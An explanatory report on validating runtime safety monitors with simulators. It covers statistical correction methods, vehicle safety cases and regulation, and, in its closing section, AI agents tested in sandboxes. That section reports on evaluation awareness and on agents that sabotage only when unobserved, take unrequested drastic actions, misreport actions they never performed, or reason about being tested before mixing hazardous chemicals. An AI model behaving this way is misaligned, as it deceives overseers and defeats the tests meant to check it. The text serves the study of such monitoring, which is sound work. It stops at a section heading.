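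Suppose the monitor misses 5% of a very large number of simulated failures. In a paired sample of 100 failures, it misses 12 on the real machine and 6 in the simulator. The estimated miss rate on the real machine is 5% + (12% − 6%) = 11%. This is lower than the measured 12% because the sampled failures were slightly harder than usual, as the monitor missed 6% of them in the simulator, compared with 5% of all simulated failures.

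The correction removes the bias on average, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the monitor misses enough of the same failures in simulation as in the real runs. If the six simulated misses are all among the 12 real ones, the 95% margin is about 4.7 points, compared with 6.4 points from the real runs alone. If the simulated and real misses never coincide, the margin grows to 8.2 points, and the tester would get a more precise estimate by using only the real runs.

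The example also assumes that the system fails in both runs of every pair. If it fails in only one, there is no pair of alarms to compare. A tester can avoid this by scoring whole runs, giving 1 to a run that ends in a failure without a timely alarm and 0 to any other. The tester then corrects the rate of undetected failures per run, corrects the rate of all failures per run in the same way, and divides the first by the second to get the miss rate.

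### How much a correlated simulator is worth

The method of control variates adds a weight, β, that limits the influence of a poor simulator:

estimate = real average + β × (average of the simulator-only runs − simulated average in the pairs).

With β = 1 and a very large number of simulated runs, this is the correction above. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best weight from the pairs and show what it achieves. Let r be the correlation between real results and their simulated twins, n the number of pairs and k the number of additional simulated runs. The variance of the estimate is then the variance from n real runs alone, multiplied by

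1 − r² × k/(k + n).

With unlimited simulation, this factor falls to 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.8, 100 real runs combined with simulation give the same precision as 100/0.36 = 278 real runs alone. At a correlation of 0.3, they give the same precision as 110. In the example, the best weight is 0.94 if all the misses in simulation are also misses in the real runs, and close to zero if none are.

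An inaccurate simulator can still be useful here if its errors are consistent. One that always puts the next car two metres too far away would be ideal for estimating the average distance, because the simulated and real distances would differ by the same amount in every pair. A more realistic simulator whose errors vary unpredictably from run to run would help less.

The studies by Badithela and Luo and their colleagues show how much the gain varies. Their tests measured distances, tracking errors and task scores, but none measured a monitor's errors.

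| Test | Pairs | Correlation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 0.995 | 138 pairs worth 807 real samples |
| Robot arm, policy trained on one task | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% of real trials saved |
| Robot arm, π0 policy, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% of real trials saved |
| Robot arm, π0 policy, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
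| Four-legged robot, error in following speed commands | 200 | 0.07 | Almost none |

The driving result is exceptional because the simulator reconstructed each scene from sensor recordings of the same real drive. The robot arm experiment is closer to an ordinary test. Badithela and colleagues used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the policy trained on one task, 700 additional simulations reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.160 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula would allow a saving of up to 52% at a correlation of 0.72. The actual saving was smaller, probably because the method uses a fixed weight of 1 and intervals wide enough to remain valid in small samples.

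The two π0 tests used the same robot and simulator. The fourth starting position was harder than the others both in simulation and in reality, and this contrast apparently produced most of the correlation. When the researchers excluded that position, the simulator no longer predicted which real trials would go well. A correlation measured across easy and hard scenarios therefore doesn't show that the simulator will help within the hard ones, where a monitor's misses matter most.

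For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues tried to strengthen the weak correlation by training a small network on 50 of the 200 pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and the speed command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 pairs would then give the same precision as 200 real runs. The 50 training pairs bring the total to 195, so the tester saves about five runs.

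The correlation is hard to measure precisely. With 60 pairs, a measured value of 0.72 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.82, so those pairs could be as informative as 89 to 186 real runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, estimates that telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Even when the corrected estimate is right on average, its margin of error can be too small. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that a poor predictor widened the confidence intervals but added almost no bias, as long as the predictor was fixed in advance. When the predictor was fitted on the same measured cases used to correct it, and only 10% of cases had measured results, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 58% of the time. Cross-fitting largely solved this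 problem. It splits the measured cases into groups and uses each group to correct a predictor fitted on the others.

Badithela and colleagues found a similar problem with control variates. They used one version of a simulator in place of reality and another, with different lighting, as the simulation. This let them check the intervals against a result from many more runs. The control-variate intervals contained this result less often than intended, and adding simulations could make them worse. The intervals from prediction-powered inference avoided the problem because the researchers computed them with a method that is valid for any sample size.

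### Real runs without a twin

Testers often cannot reproduce a real run in a simulator. In a block-stacking test, for example, they would need the exact position of every block relative to the robot. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulated twin with a neural network that predicts the real result from data that is easy to record. For block stacking, this was a photograph of the blocks before the robot moved. The researchers trained the network on 5,000 simulated attempts, adjusted it on 100 real ones, and applied it to photographs of 200 more real arrangements that the robot never attempted. They also used the real attempts to correct the network's average error, with cross-fitting.

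The 5,000 simulated attempts may come from any source, because they only train the network. The 100 attempts and 200 photographs must come from the conditions where the robot will work, because they determine what the estimate describes. The method reduced variance by up to 38.4%, but that figure comes from a driving test that used a full simulation in place of the real world. In another driving test, results from the United States reduced the variance of an estimate for Germany by 15% to 20%. That test compared planned paths with recorded ones, and the system never drove a real car.

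Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, need neither twins nor a predictor for individual runs. Their method tests every possible value of the real rate by betting against it. The tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each real result y, which is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the tester chooses a stake λ. The result then multiplies the wealth by

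1 + λ(y − μ),

where μ is the value under test. If μ is the true rate, the bets are fair and wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore reject any value against which wealth reaches 20, and the values that remain form a 95% interval.

With a claimed miss rate of 5% and a constant stake of 4, each miss multiplies the wealth by 4.8 and each catch multiplies it by 0.8. If the monitor misses three of the first ten real failures, the wealth reaches about 23, and the tester can reject the claim.

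Simulations affect only how much the tester bets. The tester collects the mean and variance from many simulators and gives more weight to those that have predicted the real results well so far. Bad simulators lead to bad bets, which widen the interval but do not make it invalid. Unlike an ordinary interval, it also remains valid if the tester looks at the results after every run and stops whenever the answer seems clear.

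Chen and Weng tested the method on invented distributions and on data from a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a mobile robot arm. Its intervals were 52% narrower on average than those of nine other methods, 32% narrower with at most 30 real samples, and 10% narrower with at most ten. For the four-legged robot and the arm, the "simulators" were lists of invented means and variances that modelled neither machine, so the gains there are evidence for the betting method but not for the value of realistic simulation.

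### Why rare failures limit the gain

All these methods need real runs in which simulation and reality can disagree about the outcome that matters. Suppose a simulated car has an undetected failure once in 10,000 runs, and a tester makes 100 ordinary paired runs. Almost certainly, none contains an undetected failure, either simulated or real. Every difference is then zero, so the correction is zero, and so is any margin of error based on the spread of the differences. Yet 100 clean runs cannot rule out a real undetected-failure rate of almost 3%. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses predictions to decide which cases to measure, reports intervals that fell far short of their stated coverage on a dataset of rare events.

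Staging failures helps, but showing that a monitor's miss rate is very low still requires many of them. Suppose a tester using Chen and Weng's betting rule wants to rule out a miss rate of 1%, and the monitor catches every real failure. The stake is capped so that wealth never becomes negative, and at the cap each catch multiplies wealth by 1/0.99. Wealth therefore takes at least 299 real failures to reach 20, exactly as many as without a simulator. Better simulations can help the tester choose the largest stake sooner, but they cannot raise the cap.

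Rarity also limits the correlation. If the simulator reproduces only half of the rare undetected failures and produces no false ones, r² is about one half. The variance then falls by at most half, so even with unlimited simulation, 100 real runs give about the same precision as 200 real runs alone. The simulator doesn't help with the failures it misses, which may include those that most need explaining.

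Luo, Yang and colleagues restrict their claims to averages and describe measuring extreme risks as a separate task. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) makes the related point that methods for estimating an average are inefficient at finding rare failures. It uses pairs to choose which scenarios to run next on the real system, looking for different kinds of failure. This helps find what a monitor misses but, like EvoEye's search, does not by itself give a miss rate.

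Paired correction is therefore most useful for quantities that vary in every run, such as warning time, and for false alarm rates of a few per cent. A hundred failures staged on a track could show, with a fairly small margin of error, that warnings come half a second later on the real car than in simulation, but they would be too few to show that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures.

### Checking the model during operation

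Once a system is in use, every run is real, but nobody knows its outcome in advance. One approach is to check whether the world still behaves as assumed in the safety evidence. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, do this for systems whose safety evidence is a mathematical proof. The proof shows that every run allowed by a model of the controller and the physics is safe. During operation, a monitor checks whether the model could have produced the change between successive measurements.

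For example, a proof might assume that full braking slows a car by at least 6 metres per second every second. If the car brakes fully from 20 metres per second, its speed half a second later should be no more than 17. A measured speed of 18.5 means the road is more slippery than the model allows, so the proof no longer applies and the monitor starts the fallback. It does this even if the car is still far from any obstacle, because a collision may be unavoidable by the time the car is close to one.

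As long as the check succeeds, the proof's conclusion applies to the real system. This is a stronger guarantee than any statistical test provides, but it requires a correct proof, known limits on sensor errors and a safe fallback. Mitsch and Platzer also distinguish unsafe commands from errors in the model. The monitor can replace an unsafe command before it reaches the brakes, but it can detect physics that the model didn't predict only from the effects. Their recovery theorem for model errors therefore assumes that the fallback takes over at the start of the violation.

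As with novelty detection, some alarms will be false, because a car with weak brakes on an empty road may still finish its trip safely. A model with wider limits would cause fewer false alarms, but the researcher would have to prove the car safe under worse conditions.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applied the idea to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The part under test turns a planned path into steering and acceleration. Its code was too complicated to prove correct directly, so Ishii used a simpler model that allows any steering and acceleration within certain limits. A computer-checked proof shows that a vehicle within those limits stays close to its planned path and speed. Ishii recorded signals from Autoware and checked afterwards whether they met the model's conditions.

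Autoware reached its target points to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second. Both test environments were simulators, one simple and one with a physics engine, and the only task was a single drive on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo. The experiment therefore shows that the check works on practical driving software, but it doesn't measure how often driving on a real road would violate the model. The proof also covers only how well the car follows its path. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the car can follow a dangerous path perfectly and pass every check.

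### Keeping an error limit valid as data arrive

Learned systems rarely come with such a proof. Some have a barrier certificate instead, a function B that gives each state of the system a danger value. The value is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If all three conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value at the start. A drone with a starting danger value of 0.05 would have at most a 5% chance of a crash. But if a neural network learns B from simulated flights, the third condition may fail in real wind.

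Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test that condition during each run by betting against it. The method multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by

1 + λ × (new value of B − previous value of B).

It sets λ from earlier steps in the same run and raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. With λ = 4, a value that rose by 0.05 at every step would multiply the score by 1.2 each time and set off the alarm at the 17th step. Occasional rises would have little effect if later falls cancelled them out.

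If the certificate's condition holds, the chance of any alarm during a run is at most 5%. Unlike conformal calibration, the method needs no calibration runs, but it must measure the state that B depends on. The guarantee covers only alarms raised while the condition is true, not every alarm in a failure-free run. The method also doesn't limit the miss rate, and a sudden failure could be over before the score reaches 20. Cao and colleagues stress that an alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction that the system is about to become unsafe.

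The researchers evaluated the method on benchmark systems with valid and invalid certificates, and on a learned policy that turns images and instructions into robot actions. Combining the alarm with a fixed intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs of that policy, and monitoring took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step. The reduction depends on both the alarm and the intervention, so it does not measure how many failures the monitor alone would catch.

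*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for monitoring a system's average error over many cases instead of a single run. In every round, people provide the correct answers for a few cases, and another model estimates them for many more. The cases with known answers correct the model's estimates, just as real runs correct simulated ones. The method then calculates a lower limit for the average error since release and an upper limit for the error before release. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

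If the average error never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm stays below a chosen level, no matter how long the system runs or how poor the second model is. The experiments covered image classification, language models and a telecommunications task, but no robots or vehicles.

A company could use this method to track a runtime monitor's error rates after release. False alarms would be easier to measure, since staff could review a random sample of alarms. To count misses, they would also have to examine runs without an alarm, almost all of which would be uneventful.

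The method can also be slow, because it averages over the whole period since release. Suppose a monitor's error rate is 2% for 100 days and then jumps to 10% after a camera change. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the running average doesn't cross 3% until the 15th day after the change, even if the company knows every outcome. Restarting the average after each known change would speed up detection, but an unnoticed change would still take time to detect.

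## Simulation evidence in safety cases and vehicle regulation

Before a company can release a system with a runtime monitor, it has to persuade someone that the system is safe enough. It usually does this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until test results or other evidence can support each one directly.

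Suppose a company claims that its driverless shuttle is safe on a fixed route at up to 30 km/h. This depends partly on a narrower claim that the monitor stops the shuttle in time when perception fails. Perception fails about once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor missed 2% of simulated failures, which gives about one undetected failure in 50,000 hours. If the monitor misses 10% of failures on the real shuttle, there is about one undetected failure in 10,000 hours. The safety case therefore needs another claim, with its own evidence, that the simulated miss rate applies to the real vehicle.

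### The SMIRK emergency brake

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete safety case for a machine-learning component, because researchers had few open examples to study. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in the Pro-SiVIC simulator. Its operating domain is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

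When the radar finds an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. If the network detects one, a monitor rebuilds the part of the image around the object, using an autoencoder as SelfOracle does. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, the monitor rejects the detection and SMIRK does not brake.

When SMIRK's monitor rejects a detection, the system does nothing, which makes false alarms unusually dangerous. The car may brake hard for a traffic cone if the monitor misses a mistaken detection, but it may drive on towards a person if the monitor raises a false alarm. SMIRK also permanently treats a rejected object as an anomaly, so one false alarm is enough to prevent braking.

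The central claim is that the pedestrian detector and its monitor meet their safety requirements within the operating domain. Borg and colleagues derived these requirements from two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. They supported the claim with 34 documents, following a method from the University of York called AMLAS. Engineers who had not developed the network then tested it on 208,884 simulated images of people and shapes that were not in the training data:

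| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the monitor, the detector made too many false detections. The monitor corrected this but also rejected 2,762 images of pedestrians that the detector had found, which raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues concluded that the system met every requirement. However, their written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while their results table uses a limit of 3%. The system with the monitor exceeds the 1% limit.

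The averages also don't show whom the monitor rejected. The test images showed one woman, one child and one male construction worker. The construction worker accounts for 92% of the added misses, probably because the monitor had learned from three people in casual or business clothes. By the published counts, SMIRK missed him in about 8% of his images within 50 metres, over the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and the system passed.

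They also tested the whole system in 25 driving scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with geometric shapes, chosen to cover every pair of parameter values. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity for all 25 pedestrians, including the construction worker in four scenarios, and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK never braked for a shape in the 13 scenarios or in 13 variants with slightly altered settings. Even if those 26 runs were independent random samples, the 95% confidence limit would allow SMIRK to brake for up to 11% of such shapes.

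### Where the SMIRK argument stops

The safety case covers SMIRK only inside the simulator, and Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. For real roads, the evidence is weakest for the monitor. The hazard analysis includes braking for animals and traffic cones, but the tests used only spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. The simulated world contains only what someone scripts, so the monitor was never tested on a deer, a plastic bag or a shadow shaped like a person.

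The radar was simplified too. Every pedestrian had the same signature, and every shape had the signature of a simple sphere. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed the system results. They expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real car, but they expect the parts of the safety case about data and deployment to change the most.

Extending the argument to a road would require evidence that real camera images produce monitor scores similar to those from simulated images, for both pedestrians and other objects. More simulated tests could fix the problem with the construction worker, but they could not provide this evidence.

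### Credibility assessment in European Union rules

Regulators use credibility assessment to decide how far to trust a simulation toolchain, meaning the simulator together with the models and software connected to it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to document four main things:

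- Scope: what the toolchain is for, what it assumes, where its limits lie, and in which scenarios the manufacturer validated it.
- Validation against reality: how closely simulated results match physical ones, and why the remaining difference is acceptable for the purpose of the test.
- Known error: the size of numerical errors, the parameters that affect the results most, and the uncertainty in the final results. The manufacturer must add safety margins where that uncertainty requires them.
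- Control of changes: what changed in each release, and which version produced each result. The manufacturer must store every version that it used for approval.

The manufacturer must also show that its staff are competent to use the toolchain and that simulations with random elements can be rerun exactly. The authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests. But the regulation sets no numerical limit on the difference between simulation and reality. The manufacturer proposes how to measure the difference and how much is acceptable, so the rigour of the validation depends largely on how critically the authority examines those proposals.

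The authority cannot grant approval based on simulation alone. It must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests relevant to the vehicle's operating domain, such as tests with pedestrians crossing and cars cutting in. In one test, which resembles a test for false alarms, the car must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch.

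The rules on credibility list detection rate as a possible measure for comparing simulation with reality, so an authority could ask for a monitor's detection rate, even though the rules do not mention runtime monitors. After approval, manufacturers must report cases in which the vehicle operated outside its operating domain or failed to reach a safe stop when necessary. Such a report could point to a missed detection by the monitor, but a failed fallback could also be the cause.

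*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step towards allowing unlimited production of cars that park themselves, which had been limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. It added parking tests but left the credibility rules unchanged.

### The new United Nations rules

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted the first of the two texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on 24 June. Countries apply it through their own law, and Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its safety standards in the coming years.

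The second is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft UN global regulation, describes the safety case as central to the regulation. Manufacturers support the case with simulation, track tests and road tests, and must show that their simulation toolchains are credible and that they understand the toolchains' limits. Authorities can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

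GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of a database of vehicle rules, includes an amendment proposed two weeks before the vote. The amendment would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain and describe how the system responds to failures, including its fallback. This description would cover what happens after an alarm, but not how often the system fails to raise one.

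The UN's draft guidance explains how to apply the credibility requirements but adds no new obligations. A working group was still revising it in September 2026. A UN workshop on replacing some physical vehicle tests with virtual ones also left basic questions open, and GlobalAutoRegs lists levels of credibility, uncertainties and safety margins among them. These details would determine how much simulator error a regulator accepts in a monitor's miss rate.

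### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

Two industry standards address the safety argument more directly. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise while everything works as designed, such as a camera network that fails to detect a pedestrian. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor. Under ISO 21448, developers test the system in known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and estimate the risk that remains. If that risk is too high, they change the system, for example by adding a monitor, and repeat the process. Borg and colleagues point out that the developer decides how to collect the evidence and how to argue that it is enough.

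UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole product. The developer chooses the mix of simulation and physical testing and must justify that choice. The standard also calls for indicators that show during operation whether the claims in the safety case still hold. A monitor's miss rate could be such an indicator, although it is difficult to measure in use. UL 4600 does not set a maximum miss rate for a monitor.

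### What practitioners trust simulation for

Song and colleagues interviewed nine experts about how companies make these judgements in practice. The experts worked in six countries, in roles from system tester to managing director, and each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers recruited seven of the experts through their own contacts, and nobody checked any of the nine accounts against company records.

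The experts judged a simulator's fidelity by what the simulator was used for. They valued simulation for running many scenarios, including rare and dangerous ones, and for testing planning and control. They trusted it less for testing perception, because lighting, shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce. They wanted tests of hardware failures and delays to use the physical computer or the whole vehicle.

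One expert said that even a perfect simulated world would leave another difference, because engineers often compress a neural network to fit a car's computer, and the compressed version can behave differently from the one they developed. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity could then receive different signals on the real car, so its threshold needs checking on the compressed network even if the car drives the same way.

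The experts had no generally effective method for deciding when a system is safe enough, or for building a safety argument around learned components. One company used structured safety cases, but its expert still found the top-level question hard to answer. Credibility assessment can therefore improve the evidence in a safety case, but it does not establish how much evidence is enough.

### Validating the simulator for the monitor

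Validating a simulator for testing the vehicle does not generally validate it for testing the monitor. A manufacturer may show that the simulated car follows the same path as the real one and starts braking at the same moment. This supports claims about driving, but the monitor may use signals that the manufacturer never compared. In the Donkey Car experiments, for example, the steering angles matched between simulation and reality, but the networks' uncertainty did not.

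A manufacturer's existing validation of its simulator can support a monitor that uses only the validated quantities. Suppose a rule raises an alarm when a car is two seconds from a collision. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, a one-metre error in the simulated distance shifts the alarm by 0.05 seconds. The existing validation covers most of what this monitor needs if it included emergencies and the real sensors measure distance about as well as the simulated ones. The same validation provides almost no evidence about the false alarm rate of a novelty detector that reads camera images.

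The EU regulation defines validation in terms of a model's intended uses, and Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise call for evaluations tied to the claim that a simulation supports. Testing a monitor should therefore count as a separate use of the toolchain, with its own validation. The manufacturer would compare the monitor's scores in matched simulated and real runs, check the false alarm rate at the monitor's actual threshold, and stage real failures to check how often the monitor misses them. Mixed-reality tests could make some of those failures safe to stage. An update to the camera, the network or the monitor would require a new comparison, even if the simulator stayed the same.

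If the monitor detected all 29 staged failures on the shuttle, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 10% of failures, provided the staged failures represent those that occur in use. Until the company has stronger evidence from the real vehicle, it should assume one undetected failure in 10,000 hours in its safety case, rather than the simulator's estimate of one in 50,000.

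## Testing AI agents in sandboxes

Developers of AI agents face the shuttle company's problem with software that reads files, runs commands and sends messages. They can't let an agent delete a real customer's database to see whether a monitor notices. They run the agent in a sandbox instead, an isolated computing environment with imitation files, tools and users. Most parts of a driving test have a counterpart there:

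| Part of the test | Driverless car | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial world | Driving simulator | Sandbox |
| Scenario | Another car cuts in during rain | A task, such as tidying a folder of code that contains passwords |
| Monitor | Reads images, distances or network activity | A rule or a second model that reads the agent's commands and perhaps its written reasoning |
| Fallback | Braking or stopping | Blocking a command, or pausing the agent until a person has looked |
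| True outcome | The simulator's record of positions | The state of the files afterwards, or someone's judgement of what the agent did |
| Reality gap | Clean images, simplified tyres | Invented tool replies, users who behave oddly |

The calculations for rare failures, thresholds and failure mixes are the same for agents, but the true outcome is harder to establish. A sandbox can show that a file is gone. If an agent writes a weak software test, however, someone has to decide whether that was sabotage or an honest mistake.

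The biggest difference is evaluation awareness, meaning that a language model can recognise a test and act differently because of it. A driving network may steer badly on rendered images, but it doesn't recognise that the road is fake and drive more carefully as a result.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference between testing and real use in the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model. They averaged the model's activity for text about each, then scored new prompts by where their activity fell along the direction between the two averages. The score separated test from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 when using only prompt length. On four sets of prompts that researchers use to test for deception, it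 classed 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as test-like. These results show that the network contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that this information drives its behaviour. When the researchers told the model to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, shifting its activity along the same direction restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy.

### An unrealistic environment or a suspicious task

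An agent may recognise a test because the environment looks fake, for example when a tool returns an implausible reply, or because the task is unusual, such as a request to retrain the agent's own successor. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the two causes separately in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

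An agent may suspect a test because a tool reply looks fake or because the task is unusual. Fake-looking replies occur only in the sandbox, so any caution they produce will disappear in real use. An unusual task would look just as unusual if a real user asked for it, so the agent might suspect a test in real use too, in which case the sandbox result would still be a fair guide to its behaviour.

Souly and colleagues started with records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, a coding agent. A language model summarised each record as a task, and the researchers reran those tasks in their sandbox, where another model simulated the user and the tools' replies. They first compared the real records with these reruns, which had the same tasks but a different environment. They then compared the real records with sandbox tests in which the agent had a chance to sabotage AI safety research. In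 each comparison, a model saw one real record and one sandbox record and had to pick which was the test.

On ordinary tasks, most models did worse than guessing, and the best picked correctly 62% of the time. The sabotage tests remained easy to recognise, and the models often gave the high stakes as their reason, so most of these models' remaining awareness of being tested came from the task. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test without being asked in 36% of cases, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17%.

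The study also shows that such a test may reveal little about a monitor. A language model graded each run for sabotage and flagged a few. People reviewed a sample of the flagged runs and found only false alarms. Without confirmed sabotage, there was no way to calculate a miss rate, and Souly and colleagues explain that the lack of true cases also made the grader hard to tune. They add that a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would catch it.

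### Making the tests more realistic

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures realism with a win rate. The tested model compares one record from a test with one from real use and picks the more realistic one. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test, so a test it couldn't tell from real use would score 50%.

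They tried two improvements to Petri, the open-source testing tool that Souly and colleagues had also built on. In critique refinement, the simulator drafts its next message or tool reply, a copy of the tested model criticises the draft, and the simulator revises it. The copy then picks the most realistic version. With four drafts and two rounds of criticism each, the win rates were:

| Tested model | Petri alone | With critique refinement |
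|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The other improvement, called DISH, runs the model inside the coding software it would use in practice, while the simulator still supplies the replies. On coding tasks, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but it raised the other four models' win rates by no more than 3 points.

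Part of the remaining gap comes from the test tasks, which are more dramatic than everyday use, so Ahlqvist and colleagues also recreated 50 real coding tasks. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither technique alone brought the win rate to 20%, so the environment still revealed that it was a test. Souly and colleagues had come close to chance with older models. Newer models may be better at spotting a sandbox, but the two studies used different software and questions, so the comparison doesn't prove it.

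The win rate is an imperfect measure because it depends on the model's own verdicts, which nobody has validated, and because copies of that model had coached the simulator. Making the tests more realistic also made some of them stray from their purpose. For GPT-5.5, a score for how well the test followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

For anyone testing a monitor, the most important result is that more realistic tests changed how the models misbehaved. The refined tests were longer, more gradual and less blatant. In the standard tests, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this less in the realistic tests because they no longer provoked it. Sonnet 4.6 had refused to go along with harm that was obvious in the standard tests, but more often went along with it when it was buried in routine work. Opus 4.8 more often reported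 actions it hadn't performed. A monitor can catch an unexpected email from a single command, but to catch a false report it has to compare the report with everything the agent did. The same monitor could therefore have very different miss rates on the two kinds of test.

### Robots that suspect a test

Language models also control robots, and a robot simulator can then serve as the sandbox. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven tasks that pair a harmless-sounding instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one task, the robot is told to mix a buffer solution from two bottles that turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. Each task came in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. The models chose the hazardous action in 14% of chat episodes and 47% of episodes with the simulated arm. Three open-weight models accounted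 for the increase.

In early versions, models that faced the hazard immediately often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two ordinary jobs first. Among hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, the model still appeared to suspect a test in 19% of those that asked for a single answer or plan and 6% of those with step-by-step control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these episodes, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it appeared to suspect a test and 39% of the others. Alt infers that if this pattern holds more generally, simulated tests will understate how often robots act unsafely in real use.

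The inference is plausible, but the comparison mixes different settings. Suspicion was more common in the single-answer episodes, where unsafe actions were rarer (21% across all models, compared with 43% under step-by-step control). With these average rates, and two single-answer episodes for every step-by-step one, 24% of the suspicious episodes would be unsafe even if suspicion had no effect, compared with 29% of the others. DeepSeek's unsafe rate varied much more between settings, from 2% in chat to 80% with the simulated arm, so the mix of settings could explain more of its 15-point difference. An obvious hazard might also prompt both suspicion and refusal. A fairer test would compare episodes of the same task in the same setting.

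Alt is also cautious, and finds no sign that models' suspicion of being tested systematically changed the outcome. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it might be supposed to refuse in the test, then decided that it was probably supposed to mix the chemicals, and did so. The measure of suspicion also depends on the models' reasoning, which was complete for the open-weight models, summarised for Claude Fable 5.2 and mostly missing for the GPT models.

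Even if suspicion caused the whole 15-point difference, removing it from 6% of the step-by-step episodes would raise the average unsafe rate by only about one point. Suspicion that never appears in the reasoning could have a larger effect, and so could the simulated liquids, glass and fabric. Alt says the experiments still need to be repeated on a physical robot.

*SayDo* suggests how a runtime monitor might perform, although it didn't test one. Models pointed out the hazard before acting in 90% of the unsafe single-answer episodes but only 55% of the unsafe step-by-step ones. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the model described a hazard would therefore have missed 10% of unsafe actions in the single-answer episodes and 45% in the step-by-step ones. Part of this difference arises because Alt's classifier read the whole answer in single-answer episodes but only the text before the unsafe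 action in step-by-step ones. A monitor that has to prevent the action could also read only the text before it.

### Runtime checks on a simulated rescue mission

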